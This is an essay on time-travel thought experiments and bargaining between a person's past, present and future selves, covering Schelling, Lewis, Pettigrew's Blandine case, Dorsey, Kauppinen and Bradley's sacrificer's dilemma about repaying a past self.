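# Time-travel thought experiments and bargaining between one's past, present and future selves

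## What the question is, and what a time machine adds to it

Someone who starts translating a long novel in January may have lost interest by June, and someone who gives up desserts on Sunday may want one by Wednesday. Philosophers and economists have often described such changes as conflicts between an earlier self who made the plan and a later self who must carry it out or drop it. Some of them ask what the two selves owe each other, or what deal they would strike if they could bargain. Several have also written stories that give the selves this chance by sending a traveller back in time to meet, warn, repay or overrule their earlier self.

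Nobody can travel in time, so can stories in which selves meet, or reach back to one another, guide anyone's actual choices? A story might help us notice a reason that we already had but that the ordinary order of events makes easy to miss. Or the reason might come from the time machine itself, in which case nothing follows for the translator in June.

A person's earlier and later selves can conflict without a time machine, though not every change of mind is such a conflict. In *Ethics, Law, and Self-Command*, the economist Thomas Schelling singles out decisions that people make with different preferences from those they had beforehand. If they could have decided early and prevented any later change of mind, they would have chosen differently from how they know they will choose when the time comes. On Sunday, for example, a dieter would like to forbid Wednesday's dessert but knows they will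 order it. Schelling (1978) wrote in *Egonomics, or the art of self-management* that such people behave like two people, one who wants a lean body and another who wants dessert, and that the second needs only occasional control to spoil the first's plan. Some dieters have had a doctor wire their jaws shut. An earlier self can bind a later one in this way, but it cannot hear the later one's reply. A reviewer of Schelling in the Partisan Review (1984) remarked that negotiation, often the way out of a conflict between two people, is peculiarly difficult for selves who "cannot sit down to talk".

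### Selves, agents and prudence

A temporal self is a person as they are at one time, treated as a party distinct from the same person at other times. Many writers use "time-slice" to mean the same thing, but the philosopher Luca Ferrero (2022), in *The Structures of Temporally Extended Agents*, reserves that term for the frozen instants that metaphysicians discuss. He speaks of selves because people can act, decide and revise their intentions only in the present. A year-long plan therefore depends on the person's self on each day, who may refuse to follow it.

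The rival picture is of a temporally extended agent, so that the translator in January and the translator in June are the same agent at two dates. Ferrero thinks selves can either cooperate as separate parties, a "we", or each take up a single point of view that covers the whole period, an "I". He calls the comparison with bargaining between people a common trope, and notes that those who use it usually do not mean that selves come first and persons are made out of them. But he also denies that the translator can settle the matter in June by reflecting that she made the plan. Her continuity with the January translator leaves open whether to keep seeing things as she did then.

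Writers disagree about how long a self lasts. Ferrero's selves last about as long as the felt present. For Derek Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, a self can last for decades. What matters to him is connectedness, the direct links of memory, intention and character between one part of a life and another. Where these links grow weak, Parfit finds it natural to speak of a new self, much as historians divide England's past into Anglo-Saxon and medieval England. An argument about owing something to "one's past self" can be plausible if it refers to the person of thirty years ago but rather odd if it refers to the person of this morning.

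Are a person's past, present and future selves agents, or is this only a manner of speaking? Alexander Dietz's *Are My Temporal Parts Agents?* (2018) uses an argument from duplicates to defend the view that they are agents. Suppose a person came into existence with exactly the body and mind you had at the start of some five-year stretch of your adult life, lived through five years just like yours, and then vanished. That person would clearly be an agent. Your five-year stretch has the same internal features, so it is hard to see why it would not be an agent too. An opponent can reply that agency depends partly on what a thing belongs to, and that the stretch does not qualify because it is only part of a larger agent. Dietz answers that the stretch would still have everything about agency that we have reason to care about. He concedes that a self lasting only an instant could not be an agent,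 because deliberation takes time.

This bears on the line between prudence and morality. Prudence is rational concern for one's own good, as opposed to what one owes other people. Giving something up now for a larger benefit later is ordinarily a model of prudence, because the same person makes the sacrifice and receives the benefit. But Dietz points out that a present self who will be gone before the reward arrives makes the sacrifice without receiving the benefit. On this view, saving for old age begins to look like a gift to somebody else, and failing to save like an injury to them, which makes it tempting to treat prudence as a branch of morality or politics. Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for changing selves I*, regards himself as a corporate entity made up of selves with different values, and both he and Dale Dorsey have argued that past selves deserve some say in present choices.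 Someone who believes in the extended agent will answer that a single agent makes the sacrifice and receives the benefit, so saving is not like a gift to somebody else.

### A dilemma for two players

Writers most often model conflict between a person's selves as a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but if both refuse, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Johanna Thoma's *Negotiating with myself* (2016) retells a version that goes back to David Hume, in which two farmers have crops that ripen at different times and each would gain from the other's help.

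Suppose that a farmer who harvests alone gets 1, that help from the neighbour adds 3, and that giving help subtracts 1. Each cell lists the late-crop farmer's payoff first.

| | Early-crop farmer helps | Early-crop farmer does not help |
|---|---|---|
| **Late-crop farmer helps** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Late-crop farmer does not help** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each farmer gets 1 more by not helping, whatever the neighbour does. That means 4 instead of 3 if the neighbour helps, and 1 instead of 0 if not. If both reason this way, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by helping each other. Taking turns does not solve this. The late-crop farmer has to help first, but foresees that the early-crop farmer will have no reason to return the favour once the early crop is in, and so does not help.

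Intrapersonal bargaining is the attempt to model one person's choices over time as negotiation or strategic play among their past, present and future selves. The psychiatrist George Ainslie builds a theory of willpower on it. The vocabulary has spread well beyond specialists. For example, the forum post *On defecting on yourself* uses "defecting", the game theorist's word for refusing to cooperate, to describe a runner who keeps renegotiating his stopping point.

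The farmers' case fits a person's earlier and later selves less well than it seems to. When the time comes to return the favour, the late-crop farmer is still there with a crop in the field, but an earlier self is gone. If January's translator gives up her evenings, June's translator enjoys the result and can do nothing to make those evenings more pleasant. So if a self's payoff consists only in how things go for it while it lasts, there is no dilemma, because the earlier self can affect the later one but not the reverse. Something like a game returns if the payoffs include wishes about later events. January's translator wanted a finished book, and June's can grant or defeat that wish. Whether a defeated wish is a loss to someone who is no longer there to notice it is an open question, and much of the literature on past selves depends on the answer.

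Thoma raises a different difficulty. Farmers can agree on a deal beforehand, but the later self took no part in any agreement, because she did not exist when the earlier self made it.

Selves can also fail each other when neither is tempted to cheat. Dietz describes a person who must choose between options A and B now and again later. Choosing B twice gives the best result, choosing A twice the second best, and a mixture is bad. Neither self gains by choosing differently from the other, but the earlier one needs some assurance that the later one will match its choice. *Past and Future Selves*, a short wiki entry by brook and Arnold, gives an everyday case. If money does more good when a donor gives it away late in life, the donor must trust a future self to part with it after being shaped by fifty years of never giving.

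### Two ways of visiting the past

A time machine would let a traveller reach the missing party again. What the traveller could do on arrival depends on how time travel works, and most philosophers start from David Lewis's account in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (1976).

Lewis distinguishes external time, which is time itself, from a traveller's personal time, which is roughly what the traveller's wristwatch measures. More exactly, personal time is the ordering of the traveller's life in which memories accumulate, food digests and hair grows in the usual sequence. Time travel is a mismatch between the two. Someone who steps out of the machine an hour later by the wristwatch and forty years earlier by the calendar has travelled into the past. Lewis compares such a life to a mountain railway that crosses over itself at a trestle, so that the trestle lies both five and seven miles down the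 line. Similarly, a conversation between a traveller and their younger self is one event that the traveller lives through twice, first as the younger party and later as the older. Lewis counts the two speakers as stages of a single person because they have the same mental continuity as the stages of anyone else, with each stage depending causally on those before it in personal time.

The past that this traveller visits is fixed. In Lewis's example, Tim hates his grandfather, travels back to 1920, buys a rifle and lies in wait for him the following winter. But Grandfather died in bed in 1957. There is only one 1921, and Grandfather was not murdered in it, so Tim fails for some commonplace reason, such as a noise, a missed shot or a loss of nerve. Ryan Wasserman (2026), in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, an anniversary essay that borrows Lewis's title, explains that travellers affect the past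 without altering it, and so help to bring about what actually happened. If anyone ever visited the translator in January, they were there the only time January happened. Someone who knows for certain that nobody came can therefore infer that nobody will ever travel back to that January.

Philosophers disagree about how much freedom a fixed past leaves the visitor. Lewis says that Tim can kill Grandfather, given his skill, the rifle and the clear line of fire, but cannot, given the wider set of facts that includes Grandfather's survival. On his account, the meaning of "can" depends on which facts are considered. Wasserman sides with Kadri Vihvelin against Lewis, arguing that in the sense that matters when people deliberate, an act is an option only if trying might succeed, and Tim would fail however he tried. The same dispute arises in any story where a traveller who already knows what happened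 visits a fixed past and wonders what to do for an earlier self.

If the past can be changed, a visit to it replaces what first happened there. Sara Bernstein's *Time Travel and the Movable Present* illustrates one such model, due to Peter van Inwagen, with a traveller called Bianca, who in 2013 regrets having missed the Woodstock festival of 1969. On this model the past and present are real and the future is not, so reality is a block that grows as time passes. Bianca's journey destroys the 44 years between 1969 and 2013, and the block then grows again from 1969 with Bianca at the festival. Van Inwagen adds a further time dimension, hypertime, in which the 1969 without Bianca comes earlier than the 1969 with her, so the two don't contradict each other. Only Bianca remembers the first run, and the second may go very differently, perhaps with nobody ever sequencing the human genome.

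Unlike Lewis's traveller, Bianca can undo a regret, but it is less clear whom she benefits. If she went back to comfort her younger self through a bad year, the younger self of the second run would get the comfort, while the one who went through that year alone would no longer have any place in time. Lewis similarly worried that, in two-dimensional time, a traveller who revisited his childhood would not find his old playmates there, because they would be in another part of the plane.

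### Four powers, and a test

Whichever model a story uses, its selves can gain four powers that real selves lack.

One thing a time machine adds is two-way conversation between selves. Without one, an earlier self can leave a diary or a letter, which the later self can read but not answer. With one, the two can argue, and consent or refuse.

A time machine also adds knowledge from later dates. People can forecast how they will feel at sixty, or ask somebody who is sixty, but without a time machine they can't ask their own sixty-year-old selves. Such knowledge can be odd. In Lewis's example, a traveller learns how to build a time machine from his older self, who knows how only because he learned it in that same conversation when he was younger.

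A time machine would also let people causally influence earlier events. In real life, the closest anyone comes to this is an act that is good evidence of what happened earlier, and decision theorists dispute whether that is close enough to matter.

The last thing a time machine adds is the power to reward or punish an earlier self. This takes more than causal influence, since a traveller might affect the past without doing the earlier self any good or harm. Real people can reward or punish only their later selves. They can lock up their savings or wire their jaws, and the later self cannot reward or punish them in return.

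The test for each case below is whether its argument depends on one of these powers. Bernstein holds in *Ethical Puzzles of Time Travel* that the moral puzzles of time travel are often familiar problems in an unfamiliar form, but this has to be checked for each case.

A small example from Dietz shows how the check works. If you went back and met your past self, the two of you could play a two-player card game instead of solitaire. He takes this as some support for thinking of a life as a succession of agents, which he says people overlook only because their selves seldom see one another. But the example relies on the two selves being able to talk, or at least being in the same room, and without the machine there is no second player. Even with the machine, if Lewis is right, the two players are stages of one person. It is much less certain that they have the separate interests that a debt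 or a bargain between them would require, because in a fixed past the older player has already won whatever the younger one wins.

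## Blandine: does she owe anything to the musician she used to be?

Blandine's story involves no time travel, so if she has a reason to act for the sake of a past self, real people can have such a reason too. In Pettigrew's (2018) *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Blandine wanted for years to be a musician in a band. She cared above all about the emotional side of life and hoped that music would convey feelings she couldn't put into words. She gave up time with her school friends to practise and to study, the latter partly because she doubted that music would pay the bills. Two weeks ago, her values changed suddenly. She no longer cares about exploring emotions and wants to understand the subatomic world. Now, on the same day, friends ask her to join a new band and a university offers her a place to study physics.

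Blandine would clearly rather do physics. The dispute is over whether the years she spent on music give her any reason not to, apart from what she might learn from them about her future tastes.

### Giving the past no weight

Richard Brandt, a moral philosopher, thought past desires count for nothing. He wrote that when someone is deciding what to do for himself, "we should think it strange" if he went partly by what he wanted ten years ago. His example is a child who resolves to celebrate a fiftieth birthday with a roller-coaster ride. In Kauppinen's version, in *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, the child is eleven and the fifty-year-old dreads the ride. It is hard to see how taking the ride would do him any good.

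Brandt was arguing against the desire theory of well-being, on which people's lives go better when they get what they want. If desires count no matter when a person has them, a strong past desire should be able to outweigh a weak present one. In *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Heathwood (2014) imagines someone who wants for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday but becomes strongly averse to it as the day approaches. He seems better off not jumping, perhaps no matter how strong the old desire was or how long it lasted.

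To attack Brandt's remark, Pettigrew turns it into a rule that past selves get zero weight in every decision, at every time of life. Under this rule, Blandine would have to choose exactly as she would if she had loved physics since childhood, or had changed her ambition every month. A single decision in which a person may give a past self some weight would be enough to refute the rule.

The roller-coaster ride may also be a poor guide to Blandine's case. We want many of our wishes granted only if we still have them when the time comes, and Heathwood presumes the skydiver's wish was like this. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, points out that ideals are different. Someone who wants to be honest in old age wants it even for a future in which they have stopped caring about honesty. Blandine's devotion to music was more like an ideal than a birthday plan.

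That alone may not be enough. As a young man, Parfit wanted to be a poet, and his desire didn't depend on his continuing to have it. When it had gone, he wondered whether it still gave him a reason to write poems. It isn't obvious that it did. Bruckner argues in *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being* that satisfying desires a person no longer holds does affect their well-being. Kauppinen thinks that satisfying a past preference does a person no good as such, but that it matters whether they worked towards a worthwhile aim. If you wrote a collection of poems and gave up trying to publish it, a friend who now finds you a publisher has done something for you. Blandine worked towards her aim for years, so the same may be true of her.

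Parfit and James Griffin put a harder case to Brandt. Bill has been an atheist all his adult life and has valued facing death without religion. On his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. If past values get no weight, he should send for one. Brandt replied that we can ignore Bill's new desire because it is not "ideal". But Brandt was already ignoring Bill's past desires, so, as Pettigrew observes, Bill would have no values left to guide him.

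Pettigrew doesn't think the case refutes Brandt. He suspects that Bill's values have not changed and that fear is tempting him to act against them. He then imagines Brenda, another atheist, who converts after standing day after day in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* and then has a car accident on her way home. We are much more willing to accept that Brenda may call a priest when she is dying. Blandine should ask which of the two she resembles, since her new values are only two weeks old. If her enthusiasm for physics is a passing mood, the musician's values are still her own, and she can join the band without owing anyone anything. Her case is difficult only if she has changed as thoroughly as Brenda.

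### An average over selves

On Pettigrew's proposal, Blandine decides on behalf of a group made up of all her selves, past, present and future. Her present self holds the power to decide until the next one takes over. To value an option, she takes the utility that each self attaches to the outcome, which is a number for how much that self values it. She multiplies each utility by a weight and adds up the results, with weights that sum to one. If she is unsure how things will turn out, she does this for each possibility and averages the answers according to how likely she thinks they are. In symbols, the value of an act *a* is

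$$V(a) = \sum_{s} P^{a}(s) \sum_{i} \alpha_{s,i}\, U^{a}_{s,i}$$

Here *s* ranges over the ways things might turn out, and *P* is the probability she now gives to *s* if she does *a*. *U* is the utility that her self at time *i* assigns to the result, and α is that self's weight.

The formula uses only the present self's probabilities because Pettigrew thinks a rational person's current beliefs already give her earlier beliefs the weight they deserve. The other selves can't complain that she relies on her best estimate of the facts, though they could if she relied only on her own present values.

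Suppose Blandine's selves value the two offers like this:

| | Band | Physics |
|---|---|---|
| **Past selves** | 10 | 2 |
| **Present self** | 3 | 9 |

If the past selves together get weight *w* and the present self gets the rest, the band scores 10*w* + 3(1 − *w*), which is 3 + 7*w*. Physics scores 2*w* + 9(1 − *w*), which is 9 − 7*w*. The band scores higher only if *w* is more than 3/7, or about 43 per cent. With a quarter of the weight on the past, physics scores 7.25 and the band 4.75, so Blandine could give the musician substantial weight and still go to university.

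The result assumes that the selves share a common scale, and some philosophers doubt that we can compare utilities even between two selves of one person. If the past selves' numbers were 20 and 4 instead of 10 and 2, their ranking would be the same but their preference would be twice as strong, and the band would need only 3/11 of the weight, about 27 per cent. Blandine would have to know how strongly she once felt about music, measured in the same units as her feelings about physics now.

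The example also leaves out her future selves. If they share her present enthusiasm, any weight they get counts for physics. If she weighted every year equally, with ten years of loving music behind her and fifty of loving physics ahead, the past would get a sixth of the weight, far short of 3/7. But playing in the band might bring her old values back, and then her future selves on that path would favour the band.

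Pettigrew denies that rationality requires a person to weight her past, present and future selves equally, because doing so could alienate her from her own decisions. He suggests giving more weight to selves more closely connected to the present one, for example by shared memories, shared values, or sacrifices by one that benefit the other. For Blandine these considerations conflict, because she remembers the musician's life well but no longer shares the musician's values.

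Pettigrew thinks there are few absolute limits on the weights. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, takes this to be the proposal's main weakness as a practical guide. After almost any decision, a person can find weights on which it maximised the average. Blandine should go to university if the past gets 40 per cent and join the band if it gets 45, and the formula gives no reason to prefer either figure. Burri grants that the considerations about connection are useful, but says that countless others bear on hard choices too, including that some of a person's values may be morally better than others.

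Averaging doesn't require the selves to be separate people. The weights could represent one woman's view of how much her earlier commitments still matter to her. But then nobody has a complaint if she decides they don't matter at all. To show that she *must* give them some weight, Pettigrew needs someone with a claim on her.

### The grandmother's claim

He models this claim on one within a family. Roshni's grandmother worked long hours in manual jobs to put Roshni's mother through school. Later she put aside her painting and country walks to teach Roshni poetry, music and mathematics. Roshni knows that her grandmother, who has just died, wanted her to go to university, though she never said so. Roshni leans slightly against going, but she lets her grandmother's wish tip the balance.

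Pettigrew expects us to find this a sound reason. He traces it to the thoughts that it's reasonable to want to do good to a person who made sacrifices for you, and that we can do good to the dead by bringing about what they valued throughout their lives. On his view, to benefit people is to bring the world more into line with their permissible values, so they can benefit even after they die. If Roshni may take her grandmother's wish into account, then Blandine may take the musician's into account too, because she would not have won her place to study physics without the musician's hard work. Brandt's rule would then be false.

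The obvious difference between the two cases is that the grandmother died still wanting Roshni to go, while Blandine stopped wanting to be a musician. Pettigrew replies that this difference disappears if Blandine is a group of selves. No member of the group changed her mind, because the musical selves went out of existence with their values intact, as the grandmother did. He supports this by noting that people say "I was a different person then". This is weak evidence, since people say it about their student days without believing that an earlier person has ceased to exist. The comparison with the grandmother therefore persuades only those who already think that Blandine is many selves.

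Pettigrew's distinction between values and opinions also matters. If Blandine's love of music had been a belief that music is more worthwhile than physics, she would have taken that belief into account when she came to disagree with it, and it would have no further claim on her. Roshni, by contrast, could still learn something from her grandmother's opinion of university. Pettigrew rejects the view that values are opinions, partly because the grandmother's sacrifices would then make no difference. Her wish would be equally good evidence of the worth of an education if she had made no sacrifices for Roshni.

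So far he has argued only that Blandine may give the musician some weight. To show that she must, he proposes the Beneficiary Principle. Under this principle, if you have justly benefited from certain sorts of sacrifice by someone else, you have an obligation to give some weight to that person's preferences. In the version for selves, a present self has this obligation to the past selves whose sacrifices have benefited her.

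H. L. A. Hart proposed a similar principle in 1955, and John Rawls adapted it. They held that when people restrict their own liberty under the rules of a joint enterprise, those who benefit should accept the same restrictions. This would explain why residents who never asked for a police force still owe taxes to pay for it. Pettigrew requires only that beneficiaries take account of what the people who made the sacrifices want, which may not be a similar sacrifice. He also drops the requirement of an organised scheme, citing the first few people to speak out against some form of oppression, who act without rules or coordination. The change suits selves, who never had the chance to agree on any rules. Like Rawls, he requires that the benefit be just. If parents take second jobs to send their daughter to an expensive school, and she then gets ahead through her accent and contacts, she has no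 such obligation to them.

Robert Nozick, a libertarian, objected to principles of this kind on the grounds that nobody can force a benefit on you and then demand payment. Someone who throws books into people's houses can't bill them for the books. Pettigrew answers that Nozick's own theory allows people to acquire land and so oblige everyone else to keep off it without their consent. He adds that Nozick's complaint is mainly about enforcement, and that we have plenty of obligations that nobody may enforce. This second answer seems enough in Blandine's case, because nobody proposes to force her to go to band practice.

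Pettigrew uses the example of a group of captives to show that people can have obligations to serve wishes they don't share. Only one captive can make decisions at any time, and the role passes from one to the next. Whoever has the role should consider what the others want. He compares this to a life, in which the power to decide passes from earlier selves to later ones. But he notes that the captives' obligation comes from the decision-maker's power over the rest, not from any sacrifice. The other captives also have to live with each decision, whereas Blandine's past selves will not have to live with hers, so the comparison works better for future selves. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), written for Open for Debate, he therefore says that he owes consideration to his future selves because his choices affect them, and to his past selves out of gratitude.

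Pettigrew asks how wrong it would be for Blandine to ignore the obligation, and what minimum weight she would have to give her past selves' wishes. A bigger sacrifice raises both. If she had sought the benefit, or could have given it up and didn't, ignoring the obligation would be worse, but the minimum weight would stay the same. He is less sure whether the size of the benefit matters. If two strangers each spend an afternoon looking for your lost son, you don't seem to owe more to the one who happens to find him. Yet it also seems wrong that people could put you under a heavy obligation by going to enormous trouble to do you a tiny favour. Blandine can't give back an education, and her past selves' sacrifices were smaller than the grandmother's but not trivial, so he concludes that she must give their wishes at least some weight. That need not change her decision. The grandmother's wish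 is enough to change Roshni's only because Roshni was almost undecided.

Pettigrew defines sacrifice narrowly to exclude what he calls moral blackmail, in which people do favours to put others in their debt, for example in the hope of sex. People make a sacrifice only if they expect no compensation and would get none even if everything they intended came about. Otherwise they have made an investment. Pettigrew concludes that the grandmother made no sacrifice if she taught Roshni so that Roshni would go to university, but that she made one if she taught her so that Roshni could go if she wished.

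This definition causes trouble in Blandine's case. Her past selves' claim is moving because they gave up time with friends for a life in music. By the standard Pettigrew applies to the grandmother, they were investing in a musical career, and she owes them nothing for it. He therefore supposes that they gave up that time to put her in a strong position to choose. But if they wanted her to be able to choose, she respects their purpose by choosing physics. They would still have preferred the band, and Pettigrew can insist that this preference deserves some weight, but it is hard to see why it should deserve much.

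The debt also needs two separate selves if Blandine can't simply cancel it, because creditors can cancel what others owe them. The grandmother is dead and can't release Roshni, and if the musician was a different self who has gone, she can't release Blandine. But if the musician was Blandine, then the woman now looking at the two offers is her own creditor and can release herself.

### Expecting from later selves what one denies to earlier ones

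Dorsey (2018), in *Prudence and past selves*, offers another reason to care about a past self's projects that does not depend on sacrifices. He thinks people may favour the present and future over the past for some kinds of good, but that prudence requires them to treat all times alike for the success of long-term projects.

Kauppinen illustrates his argument with knitting a sweater. The knitter can't finish it today, so the project succeeds only if her later selves cooperate. She expects them to recognise the effort she has put in and to carry on. She doesn't merely predict that they will, but expects it of them as we expect friends to keep their promises. To those later selves she will be a past self, so she is expecting them to care about a past self's project. If she gives no weight to the projects of her own past selves, she is like someone who expects one person to return a favour but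 refuses to return the same favour to another. Dorsey calls this combination "normatively unsavory" and says that it conflicts with what one owes to oneself.

Blandine needs several years of cooperation from her later selves to get a physics degree. If she enrols, she will expect them not to drop physics as she is now dropping music. This argument doesn't depend on what the musician's motives were or whether Blandine benefited from them, so it avoids the problem with the definition of a sacrifice.

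She could reply that she wants her later selves to continue with physics only for as long as they find it worth doing. She would then be consistent, since she would ask no more of them than she gives the musician. But she can say this only if her commitment to physics really is conditional in this way. If she cares about physics as she once cared about music, she will want her self of five years from now to persevere even if that self has lost interest. Dorsey's argument therefore has most force against people who want their later selves to honour their present ideals but give no weight to the ideals they have abandoned.

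Kauppinen objects that Dorsey's argument uses "self" in two senses. Dorsey must mean distinct parties when he describes selves who expect things of one another, but the whole woman, past and future included, when he says that Blandine owes something to *herself*. Kauppinen thinks the argument fails on either reading.

If Blandine's past and present selves are distinct, then by ignoring the musician's project she neglects someone else. That may be unfair, but she has not failed in anything she owes herself, and prudence concerns only her own good. If she is instead one agent who exists throughout, then the musician's efforts were her own, and she has the same reason to care about their success as about the success of what she does now. Dorsey was trying to explain why she should care about a past self, but on this reading the past self is not a separate person.

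When he says that the puzzle vanishes for a single agent, he draws on Nefsky and Tenenbaum. *Extended Agency and the Problem of Diachronic Autonomy* discusses a more everyday case, in which you decide at breakfast to have an avocado burrito for lunch, and at noon you buy one. Some philosophers have worried that you are then obeying an earlier self, and have suggested special reasons or rational requirements to explain how you can still be acting autonomously. Nefsky and Tenenbaum answer that you made the decision, so you are carrying out your own intention. They say the worry relies on two incompatible ideas of a person. You can decide at breakfast what you will do at noon only if you are the same agent at both times, since people can't form intentions for others to carry out. But the decision looks like an order from outside only if you are two agents.

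Their answer fits plans that the person still has when the time comes, and Blandine has dropped hers. Nefsky and Tenenbaum accept that people can rethink a decision in the meantime. They also allow that in unusual cases a past self can be rather like another person. They imagine someone who decides to take Tai Chi classes, gets knocked out by a stray baseball, and wakes up with no memory of the decision. If she later remembers only that she made the decision, and signs up because of it, she is treating her past self as an expert adviser. Blandine, by contrast, remembers why she loved music, but those reasons no longer move her.

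Kauppinen's objection is less decisive if selves are distinct, because Blandine might have a moral duty to the musician even if she has no prudential one. Kauppinen rejects this in a footnote because selves that exist only for an instant can't have obligations or be owed anything. That is plausible for such selves, but Parfit's selves can last for decades. Sebo (2015), in *Time-Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility*, argues that even if we are not the same agents over time, we can still be complicit in what we did in the past, or liable or open to criticism for it. He models this on responsibility between people. His subject is past actions rather than unfinished projects, but if distinct selves can be liable for one another's acts, it's not absurd to think they owe one another consideration. Someone who believes in distinct selves could therefore keep Dorsey's conclusion and call it a moral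 requirement.

If Blandine is a single agent, her years of music can matter without her owing anything to anybody. Kauppinen thinks that our lives go better when what we do contributes to worthwhile aims, and that later events help to determine whether it did. He cites Arthur Danto's remark that nobody in 1618 could have known that the Thirty Years War was beginning, because that depended on what happened afterwards. Blandine can't make her past hours of practice more enjoyable, but she can still affect what they led to, without causing any earlier event. Kauppinen therefore denies that everything she put into music is a sunk cost.

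This favours the band less than one might expect. Kauppinen thinks that present aims take priority by default, because plans can't guide people who treat the goals they have as no more binding than goals they might have had. He makes an exception when the old aim was clearly better. His example is someone who was close to a breakthrough in solar cells when a cult converted him to the aim of filling a lake with trash. He would do better to finish his work on solar cells, if that didn't require too great a sacrifice. Nothing in Blandine's story suggests that physics is a worse aim than music, so physics takes priority by default.

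Her earlier work would not be wasted either. According to Kauppinen, Dorsey holds that we can benefit a past self only by promoting what that self wanted or was trying to do. Kauppinen thinks old efforts can also gain value by serving a new aim. His example is a lawyer and former alcoholic who draws on his worst years to help young people with addictions. Blandine did her schoolwork partly to support herself while she played music, and it has got her a place to study physics. If she accepts, that work will contribute to something worthwhile.

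Kauppinen allows one exception, for lives with a break so sharp that it makes sense to speak seriously of a past self. Blandine's values did change abruptly, but she still has her memories, her education and friends who want her in their band, so it is more natural to see her as one woman who has changed her mind. On that view, she may join the band out of loyalty to an old ambition, as Roshni may go to university for her grandmother's sake, but she wrongs nobody if she studies physics.

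## Bradley's time machine: going back to repay a past self

Suppose Blandine does owe something to the selves who gave up their evenings for music. She could try to make it up to them by joining the band, and Pettigrew would say that this benefits the musician, as Roshni can benefit her dead grandmother. Ben Bradley, a philosopher at Syracuse University, thinks it makes no sense to compensate a past self in this way. In the abstract of his lecture *The Sacrificer's Dilemma*, in Saarland University's *Workshop on Welfare* (2023), he denies that a past self's sacrifices for something can make it rational or prudent to bring it about when you no longer care about it.

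In Tim Sommers's February 2026 retelling of the argument, a collector has spent ten years of weekends trying to open a yo-yo museum, and her partner left her because of it. The museum is nearly ready, but she no longer cares about yo-yos. She feels indebted to her younger self, who gave up so much, and someone offers her a time machine. The most direct way to repay her younger self would be to go back and prevent the break-up. But if she prevents it, her younger self never lost a partner, and she has no loss to go back for. If she doesn't go back, the loss remains and she still has a reason to go.

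If the past is fixed, a traveller whose partner left her will fail to prevent it, just as Tim fails to kill Grandfather. She could take her younger self a present instead, but her younger self would already have received it, and her loss would always have been that much smaller. The journey makes more sense if the past can change, because the traveller can then prevent a break-up she remembers from the first run of events. But the younger self who keeps her partner is not the one who lost him, so the traveller compensates the wrong person.

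### Taking away the machine

The argument also applies to ordinary life if later events can affect how well off someone was earlier. The collector could then repay her younger self without time travel, by opening the museum.

Dorsey (2013), in *Desire-satisfaction and Welfare as Temporal*, defends this idea as the best version of the desire theory of well-being. In his example, on the morning of 12 January 2010 he wants to climb Everest in 2012. During 2011 he comes to hate the thought of climbing it, but circumstances force him up the mountain anyway. The example raises the question of when, if ever, getting what he wanted benefits him.

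Dorsey rejects the natural answer that the climb benefits the climber in 2012, when he makes it. Desire theorists think that nothing can be good for people if they find nothing attractive in it, and in 2012 the climber is averse to the climb. Heathwood holds that getting what you want benefits you only if you still want it at the time, so the climb does him no good. Dorsey objects that many of our desires are about the future, and Heathwood's view would leave them out. He adds that desire theorists already allow things to be good for people who never experience them. If you want to be a good father, your children's success may make your life better even if you never hear of it. Dorsey sees no reason to count events in another place but not events at another time. He concludes that what you want is good for you at the times when you want it, so climbing Everest in 2012 makes 12 January 2010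 a better day for the climber.

Bruckner reaches a similar conclusion from desires that take time to satisfy. He argues that once we accept that well-being can depend on events spread over an interval, we should accept longer gaps too. Critics say this view requires backward causation, but he denies it. Danto's remark about the Thirty Years War suggests how he could be right, since the events of 1618 became the war's beginning without anyone having to go back and change them.

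Suppose the collector's younger self would have had a welfare of 10 during those years if she had never thought of the museum. Losing her partner and her weekends lowers it to 6. But she badly wanted the museum, and on Dorsey's view its opening would add to her welfare in the years when she wanted it. Suppose it adds 4. The figures are invented, and for now it matters only that the opening exactly makes up for the loss.

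| | Younger self's welfare | Her loss | Is there a sacrifice to repay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The collector opens the museum** | 6 + 4 = 10 | 0 | No |
| **The collector gives it up** | 6 | 4 | Yes |

On the view that Bradley attacks, the collector should open the museum because her younger self made a sacrifice for it, meaning that she ended up worse off than she would otherwise have been. If the collector opens the museum, her younger self had 10, the same as she would have had without the museum, so she made no sacrifice and the collector has no reason to open it. If the collector gives up, her younger self had only 6, so she did make a sacrifice and the collector has a reason to open it. The collector therefore has a reason to open the museum if and only if she doesn't open it.

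The result is the same as with the machine, and the past is fixed. If the collector opens the museum, her younger self had 10 all along, although nobody could have known this at the time. Opening it does not raise her younger self from 6 to 10, because she never had 6. So if the collector opens the museum to make good her younger self's loss, she is mistaken about her own reason, because there was no loss.

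### When does a granted wish do its good?

Dorsey's principle has many critics. *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being* (Choo 2025) describes Gary, who at twenty-one loves Japanese culture, wants to live in Japan one day, and joins a Japanese company in the hope that it will send him there. By his late twenties he has lost interest, though he has nothing against the country. When he is thirty, the company posts him to Japan for two years. Choo thinks that living there does not in itself make Gary better off at thirty, when he no longer wants it. Nor does it seem to have made him better off at twenty-one, when he was still years away from getting what he wanted.

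Dorsey could reply that Gary wanted to live in Japan only if he would still like the idea when the time came, so he never got what he wanted. The same distinction, between a birthday plan and an ideal, came up in Blandine's case. The collector's wish may have been more like an ideal, since people don't usually give up a relationship for a museum they expect to stop caring about.

Choo compares six views about when people benefit from getting what they wanted. Here is what each implies for the museum, using the same invented figures.

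| View | When the wish for a museum does its good | Younger self's welfare if it opens |
|---|---|---|
| **Time of desire** | While she has the wish | 10 |
| **Time of object** | When the museum opens | 6 |
| **Later time** | At the later of the two, which is the opening | 6 |
| **Fusion** | At both times taken together, but at neither alone | 6 |
| **Concurrentism** | Never, because the wish and the opening don't overlap | 6 |
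| **No-future time of desire** | Never, because the wish was about the future | 6 |

Dorsey and Bruckner hold the time-of-desire view, Heathwood is a concurrentist, and Choo defends the view in the bottom row. On that view, a wish about the past can still benefit you. If Helen, at fifty, wants to have sung well as a student, and she did, this is good for her at fifty.

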